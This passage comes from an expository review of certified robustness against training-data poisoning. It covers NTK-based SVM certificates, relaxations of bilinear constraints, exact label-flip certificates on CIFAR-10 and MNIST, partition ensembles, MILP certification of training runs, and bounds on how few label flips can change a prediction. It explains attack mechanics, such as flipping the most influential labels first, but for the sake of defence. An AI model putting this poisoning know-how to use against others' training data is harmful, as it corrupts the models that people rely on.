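where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes when each parameter changes slightly. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that raises the score of x also raises the score of x′.

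In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that these gradients stay almost constant. Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent on the hinge loss with a penalty on its last layer behaves exactly like an SVM with the NTK as its kernel. An exact certificate for that SVM is therefore also exact for the infinitely wide network.

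For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The known proofs do not give the constant, so nobody can calculate this bound for a particular network. If the worst score under attack is only slightly above zero, a real network might still change its prediction. All the results in the table are for infinite width, and Sabanayagam and colleagues did not test how well those results carry over to networks of ordinary size. An SVM that uses the kernel directly does not have this approximation error.

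### Why poisoned inputs are harder

Gosch and colleagues had already used the NTK to certify networks against altered training inputs, in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2025, first posted in 2024). Their certificate is relaxed rather than exact and covers one test point at a time.

When the attacker changes an input, its kernel values change too, and the KKT conditions multiply these values by the dual variables. Both factors can take any value in a range, and no finite set of linear constraints can describe their product exactly. Gosch and colleagues therefore allow some solutions that no real attack could produce.

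A standard relaxation replaces the product of two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, with a variable p that must be at least 0, at least a + b − 1, at most a and at most b. If a and b are both 0.5, p can be anything from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. The relaxation keeps every real solution and adds others, so if this larger set contains no successful attack, the prediction is safe. If it does contain one, that attack may not exist in reality, and the result is inconclusive.

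### Full-size image datasets

Exact certificates for label flips become much easier to compute if C is small enough. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, proved that every dual variable equals C, whatever the labels, if

C Σ_j |K(x_i, x_j)| ≤ 1 for every training point i

The slope of the dual objective with respect to α_i is at most C Σ_j |K(x_i, x_j)| − 1, which is the constant M_i from the MILP. If M_i is zero or less for every i, raising any α_i never increases the objective, so every α_i can be set to its cap. No point can then become a reserve point under any labels, and the solver no longer needs to sort points into sets.

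The prediction is then the sign of Σ_i ỹ_i K(x_i, x_t), a vote in which each training point is weighted by its kernel value with the test point. Flipping a label reverses that point's vote and leaves the others unchanged. The best attack therefore flips labels in decreasing order of their contribution to the current prediction until the sign changes. Sorting n contributions takes time proportional to n log n, while the MILP takes exponential time in the worst case.

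In the example on the line, the condition holds for C up to 1/24. The training points contribute 6, 2, 2 and 6 to the test point at 2, for a total of 16. Flipping the label of one outer point lowers the total from 16 to 4, and flipping both lowers it to −8. The prediction is again robust to one flip but not to two.

The drawback of this speed is that the SVM no longer concentrates on the points near the boundary. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compare the SVM to a weighted nearest-neighbour method, but report that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained competitive with larger values of C. The certificate also covers only label flips. Koh and colleagues found that strong regularisation can make an SVM more vulnerable to added points, and a distant added point has a large influence under a linear kernel.

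The method works on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For a single SVM using the NTK of a wide linear network, it certified some correct predictions against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. The SVM's inputs were features from a network trained on the images without their labels, so the guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

### Ensembles trained on separate parts of the data

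Levine and Feizi proposed a different way to obtain certificates in 2021. The defender divides the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. A flipped label affects only one classifier. If the vote is 7 to 2, two flips can change at most two votes, so the majority is still at least 5 to 4. This argument works for any type of classifier, but it assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote.

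Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace that assumption with a calculation. For each classifier, they find how many flips it takes to change its vote to each other class, and then find the combination of changes that overturns the majority with the fewest flips. Suppose three classifiers all vote for the same class, and changing their votes takes 5, 7 and 9 flips. An attacker must change two of them, which takes at least 12 flips, so the prediction is safe against 11 flips, whereas the original method would certify it against only one.

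Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem and takes time proportional to the square of the number of parts. With more than two classes, finding the exact number of flips for each target class is NP-hard, so the method uses upper and lower bounds, which were nearly equal in the experiments.

The main results use kernel regression instead of an SVM. They compare a few large parts with many small ones by the number of flips that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand.

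| Dataset | Few parts | Flips certified | Many parts | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

Levine and Feizi's approach relies on dividing the training data into many small parts, but here the ensembles with fewer parts had the stronger guarantees. The regression models in the table were strongly regularised. With weak regularisation, a few flips could change a classifier even when the part it was trained on was large, and more parts helped. For SVMs with a small C, the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR-10. A single such SVM trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than the ensembles, so dividing the data can weaken a model that is already robust.

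Certifying one test image took from 5 seconds to just under 2 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes on MNIST. Kernel regression on the undivided CIFAR-10 training set is much harder because it requires the kernel value for every pair of training images, or 2.5 billion numbers. The SVM with a small C needs only the kernel values between the training images and the test image.

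### Certifying one training run

The KKT conditions describe the optimum, regardless of how training reaches it. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) instead model training itself in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. Their mixed-integer program has constraints for the attacker's changes, every gradient step and the final test predictions. In principle, this gives exact results for networks of ordinary width, and it covers altered inputs as well as labels. The results hold only for one set of initial parameters and one order of the training data.

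Under the hinge loss, a training point affects a gradient step only if it violates the margin at that step. The program therefore needs a separate binary variable for each use of each point in training. It also contains products of continuous variables, such as a weight times an altered feature. Sosnin and colleagues keep these products as quadratic constraints instead of relaxing them, which preserves exactness but makes the program harder to solve.

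If time runs out before the solver proves an attack optimal, its upper bound on the damage is still a valid certificate.

The experiments used only linear models, with a limit of one hour per problem:

- Iris, with 80 training flowers and four features. The attacker could replace up to eight flowers with arbitrary points. Training passed over the data four times, which requires 320 binary variables for the hinge loss alone.
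- Halfmoons, with 100 artificial points and nine features. The solver proved an attack optimal only for budgets below six label flips. Above that it gave a valid but looser limit.
- Diabetes, with 320 patients and a regression task. The attacker could shift 50 of the target values by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

Sosnin and colleagues describe their linear classifier as an SVM, although their training equations contain no penalty on w. Earlier methods that relax each training step certified 0% accuracy in all these settings, so only the exact method gave useful guarantees. But it cannot solve even a problem with 100 points and six flips exactly in an hour.

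### How many labels decide one prediction

In related work, Gupta and colleagues asked how few training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the new labels and gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. This is equivalent to finding the linear classifier that gives the test point that label and disagrees with the fewest original training labels. The answer does not depend on the training method, so the attacker need not know the victim's loss function or C.

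Their proof that the problem is NP-complete starts from vertex cover, which asks for the fewest nodes of a network such that every link touches a chosen node. Each node becomes a training point labelled −1 and each link a point labelled +1, and the flipped node labels should correspond to the chosen nodes. As published, the construction works only for classifiers without an offset. A triangle's smallest cover has two nodes, so the attack should need two flips, but a classifier with weights of 6 on the three node features, a weight of 0 on the extra feature and an offset of −10 gives the test point the desired label without any flips. Adding enough training points at the origin, all labelled +1, rules out negative offsets and repairs the proof.

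An MILP for this problem needs only one binary variable per training point, but it becomes too slow for large datasets. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute two bounds. They get the lower bound by dividing the data into parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. They get the upper bound by adding copies of the test point, labeled with the desired label, until the copies outnumber the training points. They then train an ordinary linear classifier and count the original training labels it gets wrong.

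They tested 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training points. On average, the upper bound took less than two minutes per test point and the lower bound less than four. These are four of the results, averaged over the test points:

| Dataset | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Desired label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
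| Film reviews (word features) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The gap between the bounds is usually very large, and the average lower bound was below one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets. This is probably because a small part of a dataset with hundreds of features is easy to separate however the test point is labelled, so most parts add nothing to the sum. The loan and census data have only 18 and 41 features, but even for the census data, the lower bound was zero for most test points and above 500 for about 5%.

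The last column shows how often a newly trained classifier gave the test point the attacker's desired label after the flips that give the upper bound. For the digits this happened only 17% of the time. The flips guarantee that a suitable classifier exists, but training may produce a different one. The lower bound is not a certificate for an SVM either, because a soft-margin SVM does not have to fit every training label and so may change its prediction after fewer flips than the bound.
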